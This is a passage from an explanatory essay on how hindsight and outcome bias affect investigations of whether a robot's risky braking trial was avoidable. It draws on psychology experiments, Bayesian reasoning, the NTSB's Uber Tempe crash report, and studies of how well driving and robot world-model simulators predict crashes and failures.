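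In the ramp case, this means that an investigator can't treat the developer's own forecast as the true value of p. Suppose the developer thought the braking test had a 1 percent chance of hurting someone, but a careful reading of the records available that morning would have supported 4 percent. With r at 0.3 and L at $100,000, the developer's figure gives an expected saving of $300 from simulating first. The 4 percent figure gives $1,200, which is more than the simulation's cost of $1,000. An investigator who accepted the developer's forecast, perhaps to avoid hindsight bias, would excuse an avoidable trial. The investigator should use the probability that the evidence supported at decision time, which people can underestimate beforehand as well as overestimate afterwards.

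Hindsight bias can also affect how much care developers take once they have seen a few such rulings. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) modelled auditors who expect judges to show hindsight bias, and concluded that these auditors will probably take excessive care. Robot developers might likewise simulate ramps even where the simulation costs more than it saves. If developers tend to underestimate risk, however, fear of a harsh inquiry could push them closer to the right amount of care. Peters makes this point about negligence law in general, but adds that a defendant would then have to meet a standard that no reasonable person would have thought appropriate at the time. A policy that improves safety overall could therefore still be unfair to the party being judged.

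### Professional judges

Professional judges, like undergraduates, appear to show hindsight bias when they assess negligence. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case and told only some of them what harm had followed. The judges were about 31 years old on average and had between one and eight years of trial experience. According to a summary of the study, Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, those who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The statistical analysis suggested that they were more likely to find negligence because they thought the harm more foreseeable.

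The same judges also answered a broader question, whether some kind of harm had been foreseeable, and here the two groups did not differ significantly. This question is relevant to p, which is also the chance of any harm from the trial, not only of the slide that hurt the porter. But Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the groups understood the question differently. Judges who knew the outcome probably thought of that outcome, while the others had to guess what "harm" might cover. If so, one group rated a single event and the other a class of events. A single event can't be more probable than a class that includes it, so similar ratings could conceal a bias, and an inquiry might not escape the bias by asking about harm in general.

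Oeberst and Goeckenjan describe the earlier evidence on judges as "sparse and mixed", in contrast to the many studies of students and potential jurors. But one larger study, *Inside the Judicial Mind*, reports that hindsight bias significantly affected the decisions of 167 US federal magistrate judges. The judges seemed less susceptible than lay people to two of the five errors tested, neither of which was hindsight bias.

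Peters warns against applying such results directly to court cases. Real cases have higher stakes and more detailed facts, and jurors deliberate together and feel accountable for what they decide. He doubts that any one of these features removes the bias, but thinks together they could weaken it considerably. The same may be true of a thorough accident inquiry, but an engineer writing a short report on the robot to a tight deadline has less protection from the bias.

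### Fixing the probability

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, in which Kneer and Skoczeń studied how an outcome affects blame and then tried to prevent that effect.

Half of the experiments concerned a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, whose seasonal workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money meant for flood barriers on new kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others read that a sudden downpour flooded the lodgings and killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths rated the flood as more probable and Ms Russel as more negligent, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment. They were also less willing to say that she had good reasons to expect no flood. That question comes close to asking for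 an ex ante judgment, yet the ending affected answers to it (d = 0.78) at least as much as it affected the probability ratings (d = 0.66).

The other five experiments used a story about a driver, John, who speeds through an intersection on a usually deserted highway to test a recently repaired car. Like the braking test, this is a trial, because John acts in the real world partly to learn something. In one version he injures another driver. The results were much the same as for the flood, though nobody asked participants whether John could have tested the car somewhere safer.

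The difference between endings could reflect what people think probability means rather than a mistake. To check this, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 people both versions of the farm story side by side. About four in five gave the two farmers probabilities within five points of each other, and a similar share rated their negligence identically. So most people don't believe the outcome should affect these judgments, but it does when they see only one case. However, even after seeing both stories, about half thought the unlucky farmer deserved more punishment.

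The researchers tried three ways of reducing the effect. In one, participants estimated the risk before reading how the story ended. In another, an expert witness told them that the chance of a flood had been 5 percent. The table gives the effect size (d) for the difference between people who read about the deaths and people who read that nothing happened.

| Rating in the farm story | No help | Own estimate first | Expert's 5 percent |
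|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

When Kneer and Skoczeń combined both stories, making an estimate first had no significant effect on the outcome's influence over probability, negligence or blame. Participants simply changed their estimates once they knew the outcome. The expert's figure worked much better, and so did the third method, showing participants both possible endings before telling them which one had happened. With this method, the differences in probability and negligence were no longer significant, and the effect on blame fell from 0.94 to 0.48. Asking jurors to imagine other outcomes had no measurable effect in the Duluth experiment, but those jurors had to invent the alternatives themselves instead of reading one.

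Even with the expert's help, more than half of the participants put the risk above 5 percent. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as a sign that people struggle to assess probability after the event. Hindsight bias probably isn't the cause, because the answers hardly differed between the two endings. Kneer and Skoczeń mention elsewhere that the online slider that recorded the answers was also hard to set precisely.

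An expert's estimate of the risk helps only if it is right. The researchers stipulated that the risk had been 5 percent, which no inquiry can do. An expert who knows about the porter may raise the estimated risk of the braking test from 2 to 5 percent as easily as anybody else, and everyone who relies on that estimate will then agree on the wrong verdict. Kneer and Skoczeń urge care in choosing such experts because the experts' influence is so strong.

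### The same risk, judged more harshly

Blame and punishment still depended on the outcome when the expert had equalised the probabilities. This fits the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey described. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated one of its cases with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

Participants read about a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead. Before continuing, participants had to correctly answer questions about the case, including one about the 8 percent death rate, so they all knew the risk. They then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating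 was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

The failure made people less approving of the decision, but on average they still thought it more right than wrong. Outcome bias of this size could turn weak approval of the braking test into a finding against it, but would be less likely to change the verdict on a trial that was clearly justified.

The effect also depended on who made the decision. Participants rated the patient's and the physician's decisions almost equally after a successful operation, but after a failed one they rated the patient's 0.90 and the physician's 0.45. A robot that tests its brakes near a porter risks someone else's body, as the physician did, so people may also judge its developer more harshly, though nobody has tested this comparison.

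Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count in judging the decision. Even they rated the successful operation higher (1.71) than the failed one (0.96), so rejecting outcome bias in principle doesn't protect an investigator from it. Most of the others said the outcome should count, so by their own standard they made no mistake. But some of them may have misread the question, because "taking the outcome into account" could also mean considering what might happen, which any sensible decision maker does.

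Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single medical case and had no group that judged it without an outcome. Their results therefore can't show whether failure lowered the ratings, success raised them, or both. The experiment mostly separates outcome bias from hindsight bias, but someone who accepts that 8 percent of patients die may still suspect that this patient was a worse risk than most. The two biases are harder to tell apart in real inquiries. Peters describes a study in which anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Ratings of appropriate care fell by 31 percent when the injury was permanent rather than temporary. The anaesthetists may have thought that the permanent injuries were easier to foresee, or they may have judged the same risk more severely.

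An investigator can sometimes tell whether a dispute over the braking test is about the probability of harm by asking whether the finding against the test would be dropped if everyone agreed that the risk had been 2 percent.

### A precaution that might not have worked

Every ruling on exploration has to estimate r, the share of the risk that the precaution would have removed, but the jurors in the Duluth case did not have to. They learned that raising the bridge would have freed the barge and prevented the flood, and the committee's chairman spoke of "eliminating the risk" by employing the operator, so r was 1. The jurors had to estimate only the probability of a flood, so hindsight could inflate only that number.

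A simulation of the ramp might not have revealed the problem. Suppose the drawbridge operator had been as unreliable as the simulator and would have averted only 30 percent of floods, because he might fall asleep or the mechanism might freeze. He would then have been worth $100,000 a year only if the yearly risk of a flood was above 33 percent. The jurors who found against the city put that risk at 17.78 percent on average. At that risk, he would have saved about $53,000 a year, so the same jurors should have found for the city. If the flood had also persuaded them that he would have averted 63 percent of floods, they would have put the saving at about $112,000 and found against the city again.

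In Ms Russel's case, too, Kneer and Skoczeń asked participants how likely the flood was, but not whether the barriers would have kept out a downpour that filled the lodgings within hours. Participants who blamed her for the deaths presumably assumed that the barriers would have worked.

Some evidence suggests that hindsight inflates judgments of this second kind. Peters describes a study in which Neal Dawson and colleagues gave physicians and medical students the details of four cases. Some ranked five possible diagnoses, and 30 percent put the correct one first. Others knew the correct diagnosis and ranked the five as they would have without knowing it, and 50 percent put it first. People who knew the answer therefore overestimated how often a competent person with the same file would have found it. Investigators make a very similar judgment when they decide that the facilities manager or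 a simulation engineer would have spotted the danger. If r in the ramp case rose in the same proportion, from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected saving from simulating first would rise from $600 to $1,000, the cost of the simulation.

The physicians in the diagnosis study had an easier task in one respect than someone deciding whether to simulate the ramp, because they were given the right file and a list of five possibilities, while that person had to choose what to simulate. Patent law has a comparable problem, since an examiner who has read about an invention must decide whether it would have been obvious beforehand. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review, lists patents among the areas the bias affects.

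In Duluth, the committee and the jury considered the same precaution. Both heard that the city's disaster commission had recommended considering a winter operator. But an investigator of the ramp accident can choose which precaution to consider after learning what went wrong. Suppose the robot could have failed in ten equally likely ways and the hospital had time to simulate two of them. The simulations would have had a one in five chance of including the slide. Knowing that the robot slid, the investigator will ask only why nobody simulated the friction of a damp new coating, and that simulation looks almost certain to have revealed the problem.

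## When an accident is evidence that the trial was avoidable

An investigator may be right to think worse of the braking test because it injured a porter. Dangerous trials cause accidents more often than safe ones, so an accident is some evidence that the trial was dangerous, and perhaps that somebody had reason to know it. Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, builds on this point to argue that what psychologists call hindsight bias is often perfectly rational, and that efforts to remove it may make jurors less accurate.

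### Hedden's argument

Hedden imagines someone who must judge how strongly another person's evidence supported a claim H, such as the claim that the robot would slide. Let S be that degree of support, from 0 to 1. On one of his two definitions, the judge shows hindsight bias if learning that H is true raises the value they expect S to have:

E[S | H] > E[S]

Under this definition, the higher value need not be wrong. Most psychologists use "hindsight bias" to mean an error, and in that sense Hedden is claiming that part of the shift isn't hindsight bias.

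Hedden's first premise is that an outcome is evidence about what evidence existed beforehand. Anyone who knows that the robot slid knows that it didn't have conclusive evidence it would stop, because true evidence can't prove a falsehood. Hedden adds that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the slide makes it more likely that there were signs of a slide. If a demon had been planting misleading clues, he says, the outcome would instead suggest that the clues had pointed away from it. He accepts that participants in experiments get plenty of background, but thinks no short briefing can convey everything that a long-serving railway employee has seen. The file on the ramp might similarly leave out a sheen on the camera image, or a wheel that slipped on an earlier delivery.

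The second premise is that an outcome can show what the evidence supported, even to someone who already had all of it. Hedden's example is a person analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9 percent chance of the cancer, the other gives 0.1 percent, and the analyst has no idea which is right. If the exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst should use Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, to raise their confidence in the first version from 50 to 99.9 percent. The analyst has then learned from the outcome how to read the original data. An engineer unsure which friction model suits a damp coating could learn from the slide in the same way.

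Hedden supports this premise with a symmetry in probability theory. If A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable. Suppose a trusted expert had said before the test that the robot's data strongly indicated a slide. A sensible person would then have become more confident that the robot would slide. By symmetry, learning that the robot did slide should make that person more confident that the data strongly indicated a slide.

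Hedden argues that even a perfect reasoner can have grounds to doubt her reasoning, for instance if she hears that her coffee contained a drug that makes 99 percent of people commit subtle errors. He is replying to the objection that a perfect reasoner would already know what the data indicated and so would learn nothing from the slide. An accident inquiry needn't settle that dispute, since nobody supposes that investigators reason perfectly. Hedden calls his defence of hindsight bias "partial", because people may raise their estimates further than the outcome warrants, or raise them to protect their self-esteem.

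### How far one accident should move an estimate

Suppose robots run 1,000 trials. Given the robots' evidence, 300 of the trials look plainly risky and 700 look safe. If 10 percent of the risky-looking trials and 1 percent of the safe-looking ones end in harm, there are 30 accidents in the first group and seven in the second. An investigator who knows only that a trial hurt someone should therefore put the chance that it looked plainly risky at 30 in 37, or 81 percent, up from 30 percent before the accident.

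The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a trial looked risky start at 3 to 7. An accident is ten times as likely after a risky-looking trial as after a safe-looking one, so we multiply the odds by this *likelihood ratio* of ten to get 30 to 7.

With the ramp's other figures (r of 0.3, L of $100,000 and c of $1,000), simulating first would have saved an expected $3,000 on a risky-looking trial but only $300 on a safe-looking one. The investigator has good reason to suspect this trial failed the necessity test, though there is still about a one in five chance that it passed.

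The 81 percent depends heavily on how often robots run risky-looking trials. If only 3 percent of trials looked risky, the same accident would raise the chance that its trial had looked risky to 24 percent. An accident at a hospital with a careful record is therefore more likely to be bad luck than an identical accident at a reckless one.

This example meets Hedden's definition, because the investigator's expected value for p rises from 3.7 to 8.3 percent even though every step is correct. If harm follows as often as the evidence indicates, the rise has a simple formula:

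E[S | H] = E[S] + Var(S) / E[S]

Var(S), the variance of S, measures how unsure the investigator is about what the evidence supported. If the investigator knew that it supported exactly 3.7 percent, the variance would be zero, and the accident should not change the estimate.

### Have psychologists overlooked this?

In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Gerken (2024) restates Hedden's insights as two principles and replies that psychologists often recognise them, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them. On this view, there is still ample evidence for both hindsight bias and outcome bias.

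Baron and Hershey wrote in 1988 that people who know only the outcome may reasonably suspect a bad decision behind a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident. The outcome can indicate what they called "Actor Information", meaning facts that only the decision maker knew. To rule this out, they gave participants the probabilities, but participants in their first experiment still rated medical decisions 0.70 points higher, on a scale from −3 to 3, when the decisions had turned out well. Some may have suspected that a physician knew more than the description revealed, so Baron and Hershey also looked separately at decisions that patients had made for themselves. For these, the difference was still 0.48 points.

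Fischhoff's experiments also removed hidden evidence, because the students were judging what others would make of the same passage. This deals with Hedden's first premise but not his second, since the students could still be unsure what the passage supported. Each passage had four possible endings, so an ending's probability started at about 25 percent on average, and reading that ending added 10.8 points. By the formula above, a shift that large would be rational for a student whose uncertainty about what the passage supported had a standard deviation of about 16 points. That is a lot of uncertainty, but a reader could easily have that much after 150 words on an unfamiliar war.

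We therefore can't tell from Fischhoff's average shift alone how much of it was error. Misremembering one's own forecast is harder to excuse, and so is outcome bias when participants know the probabilities. The experiments support Gerken's conclusion that the biases are real, but an inquiry that tried to cancel every effect of the outcome would probably overcorrect.

### When the developer knows more than the inquiry

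Hedden's first premise matters most when the party being judged has evidence that the inquiry lacks. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that it is rational to use an outcome to judge what a defendant knew if the defendant may have been in a position to know about the risk and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they learned in that position. A company that designed and tested a product itself could easily meet both conditions.

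Sanchirico illustrates the inference with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black, the other holds 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss decides which one the experimenter uses. The experimenter draws a ball, shows it privately to a first group, and puts it back. Then a second group joins, and both groups see a red ball drawn. The second group should now put the chance that the urn is mostly red at 75 percent. But the chance that the first group's private ball was red rises only from 50 to 62.5 percent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Sanchirico compares the public ball to a microwave that explodes in a customer's apartment, and the private ball to what happened in the manufacturer's laboratory.

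The slide on the ramp is likewise better evidence that the coating was dangerous than that the developer had seen robots slide in its own tests. It is no evidence of what a party knew if that party could not have learned of the danger. For example, if the robot couldn't detect moisture, its slide doesn't suggest that it knew the ramp was damp, though it may still suggest that the hospital knew.

Sanchirico applies the same reasoning to Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, in which jurors who knew about a flood were much more likely to want the precaution. The city had built the bridge and operated it for months, so jurors could reasonably assume that the city knew more about what might get caught underneath than the testimony revealed. Part of the effect may therefore have been rational. He also warns that people may add an irrational adjustment to the rational one. But if the rational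 adjustment is too small, the bias may bring them closer to the right answer, and removing it would do harm.

### When the inquiry has the full record

Sanchirico writes that outcome information is "in some sense a proxy for what the defendant knew". If the inquiry could establish by other means everything the defendant knew, the proxy would add nothing. A robot's logs may come closer to establishing this than a human witness's memory, because they can preserve its camera images, sensor readings and the plan it chose.

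Suppose the investigator has the robot's complete record and the trial looks safe on it. The table uses the same 1,000 trials as before and shows how much the accident should change the investigator's mind, depending on how reliably they can tell a risky-looking trial from a safe-looking one.

| What the investigator has | Chance the trial was plainly risky, leaving out the accident | Counting the accident |
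|---|---|---|
| No record | 30% | 81% |
| Record looks safe, reader right 95% of the time | 2.2% | 18% |
| Record looks safe, reader right 99% of the time | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Record looks safe, reader never wrong | 0% | 0% |

The accident multiplies the odds by ten in every row, but when the record looks good, the odds are very low to begin with. If the record looked risky instead, a reader who is right 95 percent of the time would put the chance at 89 percent before the accident and 99 percent after it.

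The second and third rows illustrate Hedden's second premise with numbers. An investigator can have the complete log and still misread it, and an accident is a reason to check for that. The reader who is right 95 percent of the time should recheck a log that seemed innocent but shouldn't overturn the reading, because the chance that it was wrong is still only 18 percent.

These figures are valid only if knowing about the accident did not influence how the investigator read the log. If it did, multiplying the odds by ten would count the accident twice.

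### Facts, judgments and base rates

Courts also have to ask what an accident is evidence of, because they must decide whether jurors may hear about it. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) argues that US courts should admit evidence of outcomes more often than they do. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, one of the cases it discusses, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. The majority of the appeals court held that the driver's being unarmed was irrelevant, because jurors should not know more than the officer did. The dissenters thought this fact could help jurors decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer's account of it. Similarly, if a developer claims that the camera showed a dry ramp, a slide could cast doubt on that claim.

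Wittlin counts an outcome as relevant if it is more likely under one side's version of the facts than under the other's. But the outcome has to bear on a fact, not on the judgment that follows once the facts are known. She imagines a father who takes half of his children's money to a casino and bets it all on black at roulette. The chance of losing was 52.6 percent whether he won or lost, so the result can't help anyone decide whether the bet was prudent. Similarly, the porter's injury may be evidence about p, but once an inquiry has settled p, L, r and c, the injury is no evidence about whether r × p × L exceeded c. It also can't show how much risk a hospital should accept to learn a stopping distance.

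How strongly an accident suggests that the trial was avoidable depends partly on the kind of accident. Wittlin notes that a sponge left inside a patient is stronger evidence of malpractice than a heart attack after surgery, even if the heart attack does more damage, because competent surgeons hardly ever leave sponges behind. Similarly, a robot sliding the full length of a ramp is stronger evidence of an obvious hazard than a porter falling because a robot stopped normally and startled him.

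An investigator also needs a starting probability. Some legal scholars, including Posner, want courts to start from even odds as a matter of fairness. Wittlin prefers to start from the rate of wrongdoing in the population and then adjust for the harm, because negligent drivers are more common among drivers who have had collisions than among drivers in general. In the example of the 1,000 trials, the frequencies support a probability of 81 percent, whereas an investigator who started from even odds would arrive at 91 percent if they counted the accident and 50 percent if they ignored it.

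Pelled (2023) objects in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* that even a rational use of outcomes skews a court's view of what people did and distorts their incentives to comply with the law. He concludes that courts should usually disregard such evidence, with exceptions such as outcomes that could count for or against the defendant. The 1,000 trials show how a skew can arise. An inquiry that condemned every trial that had probably looked risky would condemn all 37 that hurt someone, including the seven that looked safe. It would never examine the 270 risky-looking trials that ended well. An inquiry therefore has a strong reason to demand the logs before relying on the accident. Wittlin sees an advantage in counting the outcome against defendants, because it gives those who hold better evidence a reason to produce it.

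Wittlin also points out that an earlier check can make an inference from base rates unreliable. People invent obvious things more often than difficult ones, so the existence of an invention suggests that it was obvious. But jurors in a patent case can't rely on this, because the patent office has already screened out applications it considered obvious. Simulators can screen trials in a similar way.

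### Why an accident is weaker evidence about r

If the robot never used the simulator, the slide was equally likely whether the simulator was excellent or useless. The likelihood ratio is one, so on Wittlin's account the accident is irrelevant to how much the simulator would have revealed. There could be an indirect link if simulators handled risky-looking trials best, but an investigator would need evidence for that.

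If agents do simulate first, an accident can even be a reason to lower r. Suppose they run a trial only when the simulation shows no problem. The ramps have two equally common hazards, and the simulator exposes one of them 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, for an average of 50 percent. In a trial, the two hazards are equally likely to hurt someone.

If there are 100 trials with each hazard, the simulator stops 90 with the first hazard and ten with the second. The other ten with the first and 90 with the second go ahead. Among the accidents that follow, the average chance of exposure is (0.1 × 90 percent) + (0.9 × 10 percent) = 18 percent.

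An investigator who says the agent should have run a second simulation must therefore start from 18 percent, not 50 percent. Suppose a 4 percent risk of harm remained after the first run, a second run cost $1,000, and someone would certainly have heeded a warning. The expected saving from a second run would be $2,000 if r were 0.5, so skipping it would have been a mistake, but at an r of 0.18 the saving is only $720, less than the run cost. Even 18 percent is too high if the second run would have used the same model and settings, since it would probably have repeated the first run's mistake.

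Such selection can happen long before the trial. A developer may simulate thousands of ramps before selling a robot and fix every fault that appears. Later accidents in hospitals will then come disproportionately from faults that the simulator misses, even if the robot runs no simulation on the day of the trial.

Suppose the inquiry finds that this accident came from the hazard the simulator usually exposes. That doesn't raise r for a second run to 0.9, because nobody knew at the time of the decision which hazard was present. But it does make it more likely that the engineers botched the first run. Suppose they botch 5 percent of their simulations, that a botched run exposes nothing, and that the 90 percent figure applies only to runs they carry out properly. Every botched run would miss this hazard, but only one in ten proper runs would, so the chance that they botched this one rises from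 5 to about 34 percent. Investigators may be able to find out from the simulator's log whether they did.

### Naming the fact and counting the accident once

An investigator can distinguish legitimate learning from hindsight bias by stating which fact about the situation at decision time the accident is evidence for, and by counting the accident as evidence only once.

The claims "the camera image showed a wet surface," "the developer had seen robots slide in its tests" and "the engineers botched the simulation" all pass the first part. Each was true or false before the robot moved, and the accident is more likely if it was true. "The ramp was slippery" is also a fact, but it counts against the robot or the hospital only if they could have known it. "The robot should have been more careful" is a judgment, and an investigator whose only evidence for it is the injury is probably showing outcome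 bias.

The second part is easier to break unintentionally. Suppose an investigator learns from old case files that 81 percent of trials that hurt someone had looked plainly risky. That figure already takes the harm into account. If the investigator starts from it and multiplies the odds by ten because a porter was hurt, the chance rises to 98 percent with no new evidence. The injury can also be counted twice if hindsight has distorted the facilities manager's memory, because her testimony then partly reflects the injury. The investigator should therefore look for a message or note that she wrote before the test.

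## What a simulator could have shown beforehand

An inquiry into the ramp accident would probably begin by simulating the ramp. If its engineers enter the slope, the damp coating and the robot's speed, and the simulated robot slides just as the real one did, they have shown that a simulator can reproduce the accident now. But the ruling depends on whether the version available at the time of the decision could have reproduced it, and whether anyone would have thought to run it with a damp new coating. If even the current simulator can't reproduce the slide, the older one probably couldn't have either.

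### From 0.09 to 0.81 on the same ramp

The earlier estimate of r, 0.30, assumed a 60 percent chance that someone would put the right question to the simulator. That is generous if, as in the drawbridge comparison, the hospital had time to simulate only two of ten equally likely failures, which makes the chance of including the slide 0.2. Suppose also that nobody had measured the new coating, so the simulator had only a 0.5 chance of reproducing the slide. If it did, there was a 0.9 chance that someone would recognise the danger and act on it. Access was certain, so:

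r = 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09

After the accident, the investigator knows which scenario to run, and engineers have repaired the simulator using friction measurements from the ramp. The same product becomes:

r = 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The table separates the two changes, keeping the 2 percent risk of an injury that costs $100,000.

| What the investigator assumes | Scenario included | Slide reproduced | r | Expected saving |
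|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stood at decision time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | $180 |
| Simulator repaired, scenario unknown | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.16 | $324 |
| Old simulator, scenario known | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | $900 |
| Simulator repaired, scenario known | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | $1,620 |

Only the last figure exceeds the simulation's cost of $1,000. Knowing the scenario inflates r fivefold, more than repairing the simulator does. An inquiry could therefore restore the old simulator and still get an r five times too high if it ran only the damp coating on it.

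### The Tempe replay

The Uber crash mentioned earlier led to a replay of this kind. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never correctly predicted her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it was designed to then wait a second before braking in case the alarm was false. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene,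 was looking down.

NTSB investigators later asked Uber how its changes since the crash would have affected the outcome. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and would have started braking in time to prevent the crash. This is plausible, because braking from 45 miles per hour at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared takes about 29 metres.

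The replay is evidence that the revised software would have coped with this particular crash, which is a good reason to adopt it. It doesn't show which revision made the difference, because the September version also contained other changes, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It also doesn't show that Uber could have discovered the fault in a simulator before March, because the replay used a recording that did not exist until the woman was hit and software that engineers had revised after learning about the crash.

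A more informative test would run the March software through simulated crossings that engineers could have written before the crash. The software might have passed, because it could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. In a simulation that labelled the pedestrian for the software, the car might have braked in time and seemed safe. To expose the fault, the simulation would also have had to reproduce the software's inconsistent classification of the woman.

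We have better evidence on whether Uber should have considered the scenario at all. Its test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for such crossings. These facts predate the crash, and the NTSB relied on them when it concluded that Uber had not adequately managed an anticipated risk. In the ramp calculation, the chance that a simulation would include a crossing pedestrian should have been close to 1, but the chance that it would reproduce the failure is much less certain.

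The NTSB also mentions that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, but doesn't say which. If they included a plan from February 2018 to stop discarding the tracking history, that plan would be much stronger evidence of what Uber knew than the replay is.

Volvo instead simulated the emergency braking system that came with the car. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. This is closer than Uber's replay to a test that could have been run before the crash, because the braking system was already in the car. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors and based the variations on video of the crash. The result also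 doesn't imply an 85 percent chance of avoidance unless the variations were equally likely. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Physical tests like these help check the assumption of ideal sensors.

### Learned simulators that leave out the crash

In the ramp example, the older simulator had an even chance of reproducing the slide. Some real simulators do much worse, and their errors tend to make actions look safer than they are. A *world model* is a simulator that learns from recordings instead of using equations written by engineers. A driving world model takes a camera image and a planned path, and generates a video of what might happen next. The preprint *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) tested whether such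 models can generate a crash that is about to happen.

The researchers chose 100 real dashcam scenes in which the car with the camera was about to be in a collision. They gave each model one frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. Starting half a second before impact, an existing model called Vista generated a collision in 9 percent of the scenes, and another called GEM in 12 percent. The researchers' own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, did so in 86 percent.

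The researchers blame the recordings that such models usually learn from. Collisions are rare, nobody can safely stage thousands of them, and the drivers who collect the data usually avoid a crash. Dangerous moments in the data therefore almost always end safely, and the models learn to predict that outcome. In one scene where a van crosses the car's path, Vista made the van vanish, while GEM stopped the car despite instructions to keep it moving.

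A model could also score well on crashes by generating them everywhere, so the researchers tried 50 safe clips from the same dashcam collection. Their model generated a false collision in 8 percent of these, compared with 2 percent for Vista and GEM. With so few clips, its true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent. If a simulator of the ramp had the same 86 percent hit rate and 8 percent false-alarm rate, and the test had a 2 percent chance of ending in injury, only about 18 percent of its warnings would be right. Those warnings would still be worth heeding when little is lost by cancelling the test, but someone who had seen four false alarms in a row might ignore the fifth warning. An investigator who looks only at the warning before the accident can easily miss the earlier false alarms.

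The study has limits. People judged by eye whether each video showed a collision, although they didn't know which model had produced it. Each model generated only one video per scene, and another random sample might have ended differently. Accurate predictions half a second before impact come too late for most decisions, and they don't show that a model could help someone plan a test an hour ahead. The study also covers driving, where the danger is usually visible, so its results may not apply to hazards that may not show up on camera, such as a slippery ramp.

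Simulators can also overpredict success outside driving. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that a robot world model predicted success in 80 percent of 484 simulated cases in which the robot's action failed. Further training that included failures reduced this to between 30 and 43 percent. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instructions specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a clean, realistic video of the robot lifting it.

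A developer who used Vista before a crash would have seen a safe ending about nine times in ten. Investigators who later reconstructed the crash with the improved driving model would probably see the collision, and might conclude that the developer could have seen it too. A simulator improved with accident data therefore can't show what the earlier one would have predicted. The researchers tested their model on scenes they had kept out of its training. If investigators instead add the accident to the training data and then reproduce it, they learn even less about what was foreseeable.

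The developer might still be at fault for relying on an optimistic simulator. The accident videos in the study came from a collection published in 2024, and training the improved model took about 1,500 hours of processor time, which a car company can afford. But this criticism is about how the developer built its simulator, and it requires evidence that someone at the time had reason to suspect the bias. Now that the problem has been published, the criticism will be easier to make against developers who keep relying on such simulators.

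### How well simulators predict real behaviour

Most measurements of simulators are more encouraging. Researchers usually run several *policies* (the programs that control a robot) in the simulator and on a real robot, then correlate the success rates. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer real trials. *DREAM* (2026) found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks with three policies each, and its simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks.

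These figures help a developer choose the best of several policies. An investigator needs to know the chance that a simulator would have exposed one particular danger, and a high correlation doesn't show that. A simulator that halved every real failure rate would still have a perfect correlation. In *DREAM*, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, while the simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) was slightly too optimistic. Such errors matter little when policies differ greatly, but an error of 7 points is more than three times the 2 percent risk on the ramp.

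A simulator can also get the success rate roughly right for the wrong reasons. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy for putting a spoon in a bowl that succeeded 100 percent of the time in reality and 80 percent in simulation, but in different ways. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with reference environments, including conventional simulators, to see whether each policy failed for the same reasons, at the same stage and under the same conditions. On one set of simulated tasks, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which policies failed.

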